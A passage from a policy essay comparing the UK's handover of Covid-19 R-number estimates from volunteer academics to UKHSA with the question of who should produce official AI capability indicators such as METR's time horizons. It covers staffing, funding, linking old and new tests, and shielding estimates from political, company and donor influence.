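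McLean's argument is convincing for the first months of an emergency but weaker for a weekly estimate in its second year, because somebody has to repeat the calculation even if they learn little from it. Medley himself was often uncomfortable that a voluntary group was providing official government statistics.

### The handover in July 2021

The government had not originally planned to rely on universities this way. According to Ferguson, the plan around the time of the 2009 flu pandemic was for PHE to provide the "official" modelling and for universities to offer second opinions. PHE's modelling team was good but too small for a pandemic, and Ferguson thought PHE's leaders were slow to move analysts from routine work to Covid-19.

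The government built its own capacity over the following year. In May 2020 it created the Joint Biosecurity Centre (JBC), which later became part of UKHSA, to improve its grasp of the data. *Witness Statement of Professor Graham Medley* (2025) describes many meetings at which Medley helped the JBC and UKHSA learn to produce national and regional estimates of R and projections for the following weeks.

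UKHSA took over modelling R on 23 July 2021. Its announcement, *UK Health Security Agency to take on the modelling of the R*, gave two reasons. Academics who had volunteered large amounts of their own time could return to their usual research, and Jenny Harries, UKHSA's chief executive, considered it "only right" for government scientists to take over operational monitoring such as the assessment of R. Medley welcomed the change and said he was confident UKHSA could continue and develop the work.

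The announcement also promised that neither the modelling nor its publication would change meaningfully. UKHSA would use an "almost identical process", and the academic groups would keep contributing to it. Little of the work moved, as the table shows.

| Task | Before the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying health data | Largely PHE | UKHSA, which absorbed PHE |
| Running the models | University groups, one of them jointly with PHE | University groups, some of them jointly with UKHSA |
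| Combining the results | DSTL | Almost the same process, with UKHSA crediting DSTL's work |
| Agreeing the range | SPI-M-O | UKHSA's Epidemiology Modelling Review Group |
| Approving publication | SAGE or its co-chairs | UKHSA's chief executive |

The Epidemiology Modelling Review Group examined the models' results and agreed the consensus statement. Paul Birrell, a Cambridge modeller, told Freeguard that the people running the models kept the same workflow and met at a similar time, but explained their results to a slightly different audience.

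In a statement of 3 November 2021, *Epidemiology Modelling Review Group* (2021), UKHSA took responsibility for the contents but thanked ten universities and two research institutes for contributing to the estimates. It also credited SPI-M-O with developing the methods. SAGE continued to see at least some of the new group's work, and considered the statement of 1 September at a meeting on 9 September, according to UKHSA's *EMRG* (2021).

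The handover therefore relieved academics of less work than the announcement implied. They no longer had to agree and defend an official figure every week, but several groups still had to run their models to help produce it. Automation probably made this easier. Imperial, for example, had invested heavily in software that processed new data and ran its models automatically.

The weekly series ended on 1 April 2022, nine days after SPI-M-O's last meeting, so UKHSA had almost no time to show that it could maintain the weekly estimate without the committee.

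### Whether the estimates got better or worse

There is little sign that the quality of the estimates changed after the handover, but a modest change would have been hard to detect because nobody can observe R directly. The study that found England's consensus estimates robust covered periods before and after the handover, but it tested the method of combining models, not the effect of changing who produced the estimates.

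The published ranges were also wide enough that slightly worse modelling could have gone unnoticed. On 3 November 2021, UKHSA put R in England between 0.9 and 1.1, after rounding outwards to one decimal place. After five rounds of transmission, 100 infections would become 59 if R were 0.9 and 161 if it were 1.1.

Some weaknesses of the R estimates did not depend on who produced them. After the handover, the statistician Kevin McConway warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to latest R number and growth rate estimates* that the estimates were not up to date "and never have been". They reflected transmission two to three weeks earlier, because infections take time to appear in the data. UKHSA also acknowledged that R becomes less useful when many people are immune.

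UKHSA faced a serious data problem in autumn 2021, after a laboratory reported incorrect negative test results. It left that laboratory's data out of the models for south-west England and Wales, explained that case rates might still be affected, and warned that earlier estimates of R might change. This response was sensible, and it is also an argument for putting an agency in charge, because the people who published the estimate could deal with a fault in the testing system as part of their ordinary jobs.

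Putting UKHSA's chief executive in charge of approving R was a smaller step towards politics than it might seem, because SAGE's co-chairs had also been senior government officials. The co-chairs could advise against releasing an estimate, though the procedure then called for a public statement that SAGE had not approved it.

### What officials, modellers and the Inquiry concluded

According to *Chapter 5*, many university groups spent the first months of the pandemic both monitoring the epidemic and modelling how it might develop. As the government expanded its own capacity in the summer and autumn of 2020, it could divide the work more clearly and reserve academics' time for the questions that most needed them. If this account is right, the volunteer academics remained responsible for estimating R for most of a year after the government began building its own capacity.

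Academics could spend their time on work such as modelling the plan for leaving lockdown in spring 2021. Their models indicated that vaccination alone would almost certainly not produce effective population-wide immunity, so a large wave of infections was likely as restrictions ended. To reach that conclusion, they had to judge things about vaccines and behaviour that nobody could yet measure. Estimating R also took skill, especially when a new variant appeared, but *Chapter 5* notes that it became simpler once SPI-M-O had agreed a method.

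*Chapter 5* strongly favours using several models, ideally at least three. Comparing them can give officials more confidence when the results agree, gives modellers a reason to investigate when they don't, and helps to catch coding errors. Early in the pandemic, only the larger groups could quickly move staff onto Covid-19, so fewer people were available to check each result. The smaller groups caught up later, which made the series less dependent on any one university.

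Ferguson thought that requiring several groups to confirm a finding had arguably delayed SPI-M-O's consensus on the Alpha variant, though he didn't think it had delayed the government's decisions. In December 2020 SPI-M-O described the reason for the variant's faster spread as still unclear, and speculated about a change in the time between one infection and the next. Ferguson told the Inquiry that his team and PHE had already shown that a shorter interval couldn't explain the pattern.

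Ferguson also doubted that SPI-M-O had needed to be so large. Its online meetings reached more than 70 participants, which left little time for detailed criticism. He recalled that pointing out a problem could seem "churlish" when everyone was working so hard, and nobody had a clear duty to check whether a group had fixed its model. McLean remembered a more combative committee, whose mantra was "tell me why I'm wrong". Both may be right, since a chair can invite criticism without giving people enough time to prepare it.

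The Inquiry's findings cover scientific advice more broadly. *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025) found that SAGE gave high-quality advice at extreme pace, but that the breadth and length of the crisis strained parts of its operation. It also found that SAGE recruited participants through existing professional networks and relied on people who could free up time from their normal jobs. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces the passage.

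SPI-M-O recruited in a similar way. One modeller started attending in March 2020 after a colleague suggested them to Medley, according to another statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry recommended that SAGE recruit experts openly. Open recruitment should find people the existing members don't know, but it wouldn't give those people more free time.

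According to *Chapter 5*, Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia brought modelling expertise into government, while Britain was almost unique in having outside groups do the modelling and publish it. According to Ferguson, a single public health institute in the Netherlands did all the modelling that informed government decisions. Several other European countries used small teams from their health agency and one or two universities.

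Ferguson concluded from these countries' experience that SPI-M-O's scale was neither necessary nor sufficient for an effective response. He noted that several of them had far fewer deaths per person than Britain. This is good evidence that a country can manage with a smaller, more centralised system, but it does little to show that such a system produces better estimates, because death rates depended on many other things, including how quickly governments acted on their estimates.

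He wanted UKHSA to take responsibility for official modelling while keeping long-term partnerships with universities. He didn't think it would be cost-effective to permanently employ enough people to meet every need in a pandemic. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defended the existing system, arguing that nobody had presented a convincing alternative to SAGE for scientific advice. The two positions conflict more over advice than over routine estimates, since an agency can publish R every week whether or not SAGE keeps its role.

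### What made the handover work, and what AI lacks

UKHSA inherited an established method. The modellers had been combining their results statistically for over a year, and the health department had published a full account of the method in April 2021, three months before the handover. Because R kept the same meaning as the models and data changed, UKHSA could promise continuity without committing itself to an obsolete measure.

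An agency that took over METR's or AISI's time horizon estimates would have a harder job, because models keep becoming too capable for the existing tests to measure. It would need to develop more difficult tests to extend the series, as well as run the calculation. A written method can help, but much of the skill belongs to the people who built the original tests.

UKHSA had less trouble getting data because the government already controlled most of what it needed. PHE had been supplying the universities with figures on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, so the academics had depended on the government more than it had depended on them. UKHSA therefore needed no new right to demand data when it took over estimating R. By contrast, AISI would not automatically get METR's access to a company's internal records if it took over an indicator that relied on them.

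AI measurement comes closest to meeting the staffing condition, at least in Britain. AISI already employs people who can build and run difficult tests, whereas PHE started the pandemic with too few modellers. But UKHSA could draw on long relationships with universities. Imperial and PHE had shared a publicly funded research unit since 2014, and some researchers held posts at both. One of them, Steven Riley, went on to lead UKHSA's work on data, analytics and surveillance. A government could create similar joint posts with METR or a university well before taking over a series.

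The old and new teams also overlapped for months, which gave them time to deal with technical problems and learn to work together. McLean once apologised by email to a JBC civil servant who had felt uncomfortable at an SPI-M-O meeting. She explained in her statement that academics tend to concentrate on points of disagreement and can sound rude to civil servants, who spend more time acknowledging points of agreement. Such friction seems likely whenever independent researchers teach officials to take over their work, and it is easier to handle when neither side has to leave by a fixed date.

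The largest difference between R and AI indicators is probably the number of groups involved. R often relied on more than ten models, so one university could drop out without stopping the series, and UKHSA could take responsibility without building a full set of models itself. Most AI indicators have a single producer. If a government adopted one and the producer lost interest or funding, officials would have to take over all the work at once or let the series end.

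The British academics were also glad to give up a routine task that kept them from their research. METR's staff, by contrast, are paid to measure AI, and have no obvious reason to stop publishing time horizons because a government has started to. If they continue, a government could calculate its own figure alongside METR's for several generations of models, investigate any differences, and make its figure official only after its staff had shown that they could replace an outdated test while keeping new estimates comparable with earlier ones.

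## Paying for experts and keeping a series going

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Whoever runs an official series will have to replace its tests often, and each replacement can make new results hard to compare with earlier ones.

To keep a series going, the producer needs at least two people who know how to do each step, in case one falls ill or leaves just before an estimate is due. It also has to store the old tasks, the software they run in, the marking code, the human completion times and the token limit, since a change in any of these can change a model's score. The method has to be written down in enough detail for a newcomer to follow it.

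The tasks also have to stay secret, so developers can't train on them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

The producer also needs a period in which it runs both the old and new tests on the same models. This overlap is easy to skip when money is short.

### Linking an old test to a new one

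Suppose a producer runs models A, B and C on both an old test and a harder new one. Model D comes out five months after C and solves everything in the old test, so the producer can measure it only on the new one. These time horizons are invented:

| Model | Old test | New test | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 1.2 hours | 1.2 |
| B | 2 hours | 3.0 hours | 1.5 |
| C | 4 hours | 7.6 hours | 1.9 |
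| D | Too long to measure | 12 hours | Unknown |

If the producer simply switched tests, the published horizon would jump from 4 hours for C to 12 hours for D. That would be a threefold rise in five months, or a doubling time of 3.2 months. But part of the jump would come from the new test, which gives every model a longer horizon.

The simplest correction is to divide D's result by the average ratio between the tests. The geometric mean of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9 is about 1.5, which gives D a horizon of 8 hours on the old scale and a doubling time of five months.

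However, the ratio in the table grows by about a quarter each time the old horizon doubles. If that pattern continues, the right ratio for D is about 2.1, its horizon on the old scale is only 5.6 hours, and the doubling time is about ten months.

Testing three models isn't enough to tell which correction is right, even though one correction gives twice the pace of the other. Testing a dozen would be much better, as long as they covered a wide range of ability and sometimes failed on both tests. The new test therefore has to be ready before models solve everything in the old one. A new test for AISI's cyber tasks may already be late, since Claude Mythos Preview no longer fails on the longest ones.

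A producer can also run the older models on the new test and restart the whole series. This works only if those models are still available, but developers withdraw old models from sale. Including some open-weight models from the start would be sensible, because the producer can keep copies and rerun them at any time.

### How two Covid-19 series ended

The COVID Tracking Project was a volunteer group of data analysts, researchers and journalists, brought together by *The Atlantic*. It compiled American figures on tests, cases, hospital patients and deaths. According to Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates*, the founders planned to do this for a couple of weeks at most, until the federal government made their work unnecessary. They continued for a year, considering every few months whether to stop and concluding each time that the official data were still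 too patchy.

The COVID Tracking Project published its last daily update in March 2021, after federal agencies had released better data on hospital patients, vaccinations and local testing. One founder, Alexis Madrigal, thought the Trump administration had been suppressing some information and that federal data systems had also taken a while to build.

Johns Hopkins University then took over compiling the testing data, as Campus Technology reported in *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data* (2021). The university already ran a well-known dashboard of cases and deaths, which Professor Lauren Gardner and her student Ensheng Dong had started in Dong's Google Drive. It closed the dashboard on 10 March 2023.

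Government Technology's *Johns Hopkins Ends Daily Coronavirus Data Updates* reports that maintaining the data was by then a full-time job for many people. The data were also getting worse, because only Arkansas, New York and Puerto Rico still published cases and deaths every day, and home tests had made the case counts less accurate. In its closing notice, the Johns Hopkins Coronavirus Resource Center cited the decline in state reporting and the federal government's growing data capacity. Gardner said that maintaining such a resource was a job for the public sector.

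Neither group gave exhaustion or lack of money as its main reason, so the closures are weak evidence that volunteers burn out. They are better evidence that people who start such a series in an emergency may see it as temporary. Both groups could reasonably justify stopping because official trackers now existed. Two days before the dashboard closed, the research site Our World in Data (2023) replaced its entire series of cases and deaths with figures from the World Health Organization, so the series didn't change sources partway through. Nobody could easily make a similar replacement if METR stopped publishing software time horizons, because no government institute has a matching series.

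Some academics keep doing routine work for years. In KJZZ's *This NAU model for predicting flu and other viruses is so effective* (2026), Spencer Fox of Northern Arizona University says this is his 13th year of submitting disease forecasts, which he now does weekly. The forecasts are entered in competitions whose organisers post a leaderboard every week and name a winner at the end of the season. Fox calls them fun. Few people would say that of the unpaid weekly work that SPI-M-O did on R. A competition can also continue if a team leaves, but somebody has to organise it every year.

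### Government series can fail too

Britain's Labour Force Survey failed despite having permanent staff, public money and a long history. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* gives its second-quarter response rates as 47.9% in 2013, 21.0% in 2022 and 14.6% in 2023.

During the pandemic, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) switched from in-person to telephone interviews. Renters and people born abroad became especially hard to reach. The ONS gave more weight to those who did answer, but this works only if they resemble the ones who didn't. In July 2023 it also removed the extra households it had added to the sample during the pandemic.

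The ONS had launched the first version of an online-first replacement in March 2020 and was running it beside the old survey. It hoped to switch in September 2023, but that April it extended the parallel run by six months for more checks. The labour market teams had to split their time between the two surveys. When the August data came in, the ONS judged the old survey's estimates too unreliable to publish, and the new survey wasn't ready.

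In place of the October estimates, the ONS published only three experimental figures, for employment, unemployment and economic inactivity, derived from tax and benefit records. These figures had no detail on particular groups of people, so the Institute for Employment Studies cancelled its usual briefing, as its *October Labour Market Statistics* (2023) explains.

The Labour Force Survey returned in February 2024 with more up-to-date population data (McKeown, 2024, *How ONS is improving the Labour Force Survey*), but doubts about its accuracy continued. In December, BNN Bloomberg's *UK statisticians warn of fresh delay to new labor market data* (2024) reported that the survey's replacement faced another delay and that the Bank of England was finding it hard to judge the labour market when setting interest rates.

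An AI agency could easily have the same trouble if it gave one small team both the old test and its replacement. Still, the ONS remained responsible for the estimates after they failed. It published a stopgap and produced a repair plan, and a regulator examined its work. Johns Hopkins, by contrast, was not obliged to produce any more estimates when its dashboard closed.

Politicians can interrupt a government series more suddenly. In January 2025 the Trump administration paused external communications at federal health agencies. The weekly scientific report of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped for the first time since 1952, according to Newsday. That October, more than 1,000 CDC staff received layoff notices, including about 20 people at its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which models epidemics. An official said the agency would reverse some of the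 notices, but it is unclear whether those included any sent to the forecasting center.

The cuts went well beyond one centre. The CDC's workforce had shrunk by about 27% since fiscal year 2024, according to Federal News Network's *CDC’s Ebola fight contends with staffing cuts and low employee morale* (2026). Wen's *The CDC is in chaos. But here’s where it’s devastating* cites a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* which found that updates to nearly half of the agency's routinely updated databases had paused without explanation between May and October 2025.

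The forecasting centre's best-known series survived. In October 2026, CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024) still showed whether Covid-19, flu and RSV infections were growing, often for areas smaller than a state. The centre calculates these trends from data on emergency department visits that an existing national programme collects daily, so a reduced staff can presumably keep them going for a while. A time horizon series would be more fragile, because people have to keep building harder tasks for it.

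The centre's future is also uncertain. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would merge the centre's activities into a wider data programme, according to NACCHO, an association of local health officials. That programme would get $65 million more than before, but the forecasters would have to compete for a share of it.

### What the AI evaluators can afford

AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year and has long-term resourcing commitments. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* reported that the government would give AISI £240 million, which would last about 3.6 years at that rate.

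CAISI receives about an eighth as much per year. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress put its share at $10 million of the $55 million Congress had appropriated for AI research and measurement at NIST, its parent agency. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists current funding of $11.0 million and a request for $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The request's stated purposes are faster innovation, wider adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors, so even if Congress approves the increase, little of it may go to a routine series on risk.

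METR relies on donations and received $13.6 million in 2024. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it was still seeking about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, more than five times the 2024 total, though the commitments may cover several years. If each of METR's roughly 35 employees cost $600,000 a year with overheads, which is a guess, $71 million would cover the current staff for a little over three years.

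Tests can take a large share of a small budget. If timing people on fifty long tasks cost $1 million, near the higher of the two estimates given earlier, CAISSI would spend about a tenth of its annual budget before running any models.

Testing models also requires tokens. AI companies have given METR access and tokens for its research. If they stopped providing tokens, METR could probably buy them, at least for a while, but a university group might have to test fewer models or make fewer attempts. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. It can use this to run open-weight models, but closed models normally run on computers that the developer controls.

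### Who can recruit experts and keep them

In March 2026 METR advertised a research post in Berkeley at $285,548 to $503,116 a year, according to a copy of the advert in Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, so this range is a rough guide to what developers pay. Developers can also offer shares, which a nonprofit can't.

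CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 35 people at the bottom of METR's salary range or 20 at the top, with nothing left over for tests. CAISI would also struggle to offer such salaries, since ordinary federal pay is capped at just under $200,000.

METR offers high pay, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers because it lacked talent, not money, according to Business Standard. The arrangement that gives METR near-employee access at Anthropic involves six people, about a sixth of METR's staff. Similar teams at four more developers would bring the total to 30 and leave about five people for everything else, including the time horizon series.

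AISI has over 100 technical staff who have worked at leading companies, universities and nonprofits. It presumably hired many of them for less than a developer would have paid. It can offer them early access to some unreleased models, a lot of computing power and a chance to influence government policy. A government can therefore recruit these experts if it is willing to build an institute they want to join. CAISI looks much weaker, but this seems to be mainly because of its budget and pay rules, not because it is part of government.

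It is harder to say which producer can keep its experts. None of the three seems to publish staff turnover, and a total headcount doesn't show whether the people who built a test are still there. The pay gap may well cause more departures after a few years than at the start, because people who have learned to test frontier models at public expense are worth more to a developer than when they joined. Volunteer academics have university jobs, so they may stay in the field for many years, as Fox has, but they may not want to repeat the same calculation every month. Any producer could reduce its losses by giving the routine runs to software engineers and statisticians, who are easier to replace, and keeping its few specialists for the next test.

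Nobody has guaranteed an estimate for next year. METR has the money and a habit of publishing, but it could reasonably decide that time horizons no longer measure anything useful and move its staff to other work. CAISI's budget depends on Congress every year. AISI has the most secure funding of the three, so it is in the best position to promise a fixed date, an overlap period for each new test and a fallback figure. It could still end up like the ONS in October 2023, but it would then have a duty to repair the series.

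## Keeping estimates free of political, company and donor influence

People who fund an estimate or supply its data often care about the result. The British government, which funds AISI, warns about AI but also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. METR is funded by donors, some of them very worried about AI, and tests models supplied by their developers.

Someone who dislikes a figure can usually affect what the public hears without falsifying anything. They can replace the person in charge or make that person fear losing the job. They can change what the producer measures by narrowing its remit, funding only certain research or withholding access to a model. They can also control when the figure is published and how much of the evidence is published with it. The table gives a rough rating of how exposed each producer is to these pressures.

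| Producer | Control over the post | Control over what it measures | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer academics | Low: ministers can't dismiss a professor | High if the work needs a company's models or computing power | Low with public data, high with confidential data |
| AISI | Moderate: its staff work in a minister's department | High: ministers set its remit, and it needs developers' consent to test unreleased models | High: ministers can choose the day |
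| CAISSI | High: it answers to a politically appointed commerce secretary | High, for the same reasons as AISI | High: much of its work is unpublished |
| METR | Low: it chooses its own leaders | Moderate: donors and developers both affect what it can do | Low for time horizons, high for reviews of company records |

### The dismissal of America's labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates of job gains in May and June by a combined 258,000, to 19,000 and 14,000. That day President Donald Trump ordered the dismissal of the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, a Joe Biden appointee. Trump alleged without evidence that the figures had been manipulated for political reasons, according to Associated Press' *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal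 employment report* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025) reported that economists who had served under both parties defended her.

Revisions are a normal part of the method. The BLS publishes its first estimate before all the businesses in its survey have replied, then updates it as late answers arrive. The 258,000 jobs were about 0.16% of the roughly 159 million that the survey covers. But the monthly gain is a small difference between two large totals, so correcting a tiny error in a total can remove most of the reported gain.

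Trump wrote that no one could be "that wrong". A minister could easily say the same about AISI, whose estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from 8 to 4.7 months in one quarter.

Commissioners normally serve four years, but the president can remove them sooner. McEntarfer had served about 19 months. Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the agency for the next year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and BLS critic who had argued for publishing jobs data quarterly instead of monthly. The White House withdrew the nomination after several Republican senators refused to meet Antoni, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*.

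Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the BLS since 2015. Matsumoto contradicted Trump in June 2026, telling senators that he did not believe anyone had rigged the data, Reuters reported. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47 that August. A few hours earlier, the BLS had published a jobs report with the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing, according to Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*.

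The president could remove the commissioner, but there is no evidence that anyone changed the figures before or after the removal. Under its acting head, the BLS reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. The commissioner is the agency's only political appointee, and career staff calculate the estimates by a documented method. Matsumoto promised that those staff would have to approve any change of method and would announce it in advance, with the research behind it.

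Funding problems did more visible damage to the figures than the dismissal. Mutikani reports that the BLS shrank the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes because it lacked resources. A 43-day government shutdown prevented the agency from producing an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap in its history. More than a third of the agency's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026.

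The administration had also disbanded the outside boards that advised the BLS on collecting and analysing data, so fewer informed outsiders could notice a problem. It plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that this will include statisticians, who don't make policy but whose numbers affect it. The people who do the calculations would then be under threat, as well as the one political appointee.

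An agency's leadership could probably influence an AI indicator more easily than a BLS statistic. The BLS has a large staff and decades of precedent, while a time horizon estimate depends on a few specialists who have to make new choices about tasks, token limits and starting dates every year. A new director who wanted a less alarming figure could choose a longer trend window, which has so far given slower growth, and defend the choice on statistical grounds.

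### Ministers and the AI institutes

AISI's staff are presumably civil servants, whom British ministers don't normally hire or fire personally, but ministers have more control over what the institute works on. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

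Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, but that claim was hard to reconcile with its original remit. When Rishi Sunak's government set it up in 2023, Sunak said it would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who worried that nobody in government would now deal with the social harms.

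Elected ministers are entitled to choose priorities, and Kyle did so openly. There is no sign that he was reacting to an awkward result. But a minister could just as easily end an indicator in an official series after seeing its trend. If the institute had to give notice and reasons before dropping a published series, ministers could still set priorities, and that kind of interference would be visible.

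The department also has an interest in the companies that AISI tests. The announcement of AISI's new name included an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, argues that AISI has no commercial conflicts of interest. That is probably true of the institute, but less obviously true of the department, which wants the same developers to invest. The column also notes that AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. If a minister held back a finding, the staff who produced it could not simply publish it themselves.

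Another government can also interfere. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until an American review was complete. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country that relies on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

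CAISSI, originally named after AI safety, has changed its name twice, and its mission changed along with its name. It now has to assess international competition and serve as industry's main contact in government.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that the centre's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry, because the centre works through voluntary agreements with the companies it tests. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to design a review of new models. Hatheway objects that companies would be helping to design the oversight of their own products.

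The centre's mission affects how people read its results, such as its finding that DeepSeek lags further behind American models than AISI's cyber tests suggest. The choice of tests may explain the whole difference, but the centre has a reason to prefer the longer lag because its department wants America to win. A sceptical reader can't tell from the headline figure whether this influenced the result. AISI's separate estimate is useful because British ministers have much less at stake in that contest.

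### Fixed terms, fixed dates and separate bodies

McEntarfer's case shows that a fixed term offers little protection if a president can end it at will. The term needs limits on removal, such as a short list of permitted grounds or a requirement that someone other than the minister consent.

The law protects Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) from political influence. The OBR produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, which chancellors controlled until 2010. Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, the chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. The Act gives the OBR complete discretion over how it does its job and a right to the government information it reasonably needs. It must publish forecasts at least twice a year. Parliament also limited the OBR's scope by barring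 it from studying the policies of opposition parties.

Under the original law, the OBR normally waited for the chancellor to commission a forecast. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced very large tax cuts without a forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Investors sold the pound and British government bonds. Parliament closed this gap in 2024 with an Act that requires an OBR assessment before any major tax or spending announcement and lets the OBR start one itself if a government ignores the rule.

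The OBR also has to show ministers its drafts, since their decisions change the forecast. After the November 2025 budget, critics accused the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, of describing the outlook as worse than the drafts showed. She denied misleading anyone. The OBR then published the main results of each draft and the date the Treasury received it, so members of Parliament could compare them with her speeches. An AI agency that briefs ministers in private could keep and publish a similar record.

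Official statistics have stricter rules on timing. Britain's code of practice asks producers to list planned releases up to a year ahead and give exact dates at least four weeks ahead. A 2008 order normally lets ministers and officials see figures no more than 24 hours before release. In 2017, the Office for National Statistics ended this early access to its own figures.

Even a few hours of early access can let a politician hint at official figures before their release. On 1 June 2018 President Trump, who had learned the monthly jobs figures the previous evening, tweeted an hour before their release that he was looking forward to seeing them. Traders correctly took this as a hint that the figures were good. Federal rules barred officials from commenting until an hour after the release, but there was no practical way to enforce them against a president.

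Fixed publication dates also prevent governments from misleading the public by publishing only the honest estimates that suit them. Suppose the true doubling time of an AI indicator is six months, and chance errors produce quarterly estimates of 5, 7, 4, 8, 6 and 6 months, which average six. A government that wanted to calm people could publish only the 7 and the 8, and the public would think the doubling time was about 7.5 months. A government that wanted support for a new law could publish only the 4 and the 5.

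AISI could adopt most of these rules without legislation, but it would need an exception for findings that help attackers. If a test showed that a new model could break into a common type of network, AISI should tell the NCSC immediately and give companies time to repair their systems before publishing the result. The exception could limit how long AISI may delay publication and require it to announce afterwards that it had done so. A doubling time calculated from old tests gives attackers little help, so AISI could nearly always publish it on schedule.

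### METR's ties to Anthropic and its donors

METR doesn't answer to ministers, but its independence came into public dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named it as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

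METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

The philanthropic ties are less direct. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of nonprofit work on AI risk. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI risk. Its main backers, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025 to help with safety strategy (Fortune, 2025).

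Open Philanthropy also funded the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects, admittedly without proof, that everybody expected the money to end up at METR.

In a widely read post, the writer Kevin Bass went further and alleged that the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares ultimately supports METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not check the claim. It cites a Forbes estimate that the donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which could have been worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said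 the shares had not gone to his organization.

METR protects itself from outside influence mainly through rules on funding. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations that their employees make or direct. The rule on employee donations is stricter than METR's earlier practice. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. Barnes gave this position as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

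Those rules deal with the most obvious conflict, but METR's summary of them doesn't mention donors who own shares in a developer, which is the issue in the argument about Moskovitz. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), sets a broader test. Staff should list every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks many would, and asks how people would feel about an evaluator of oil companies with similar links to BP and Shell.

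That comparison has some merit, but the influence could bias estimates in either direction. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic might go easy on the company's safety practices. A donor who fears AI might prefer alarming figures, and a shareholder might like a test that makes Anthropic's models look powerful. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's independence, and some critics accuse METR and Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt competitors. Infobae notes there is no evidence that METR follows Anthropic's instructions.

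These ties matter much less for METR's time horizons than for its reviews of companies. Outsiders can recalculate the horizons, so somebody would notice if a friendship with someone at Anthropic changed the trend much. Readers of a heavily redacted review have to trust the people involved, so they can reasonably ask whom those people know and who pays them.

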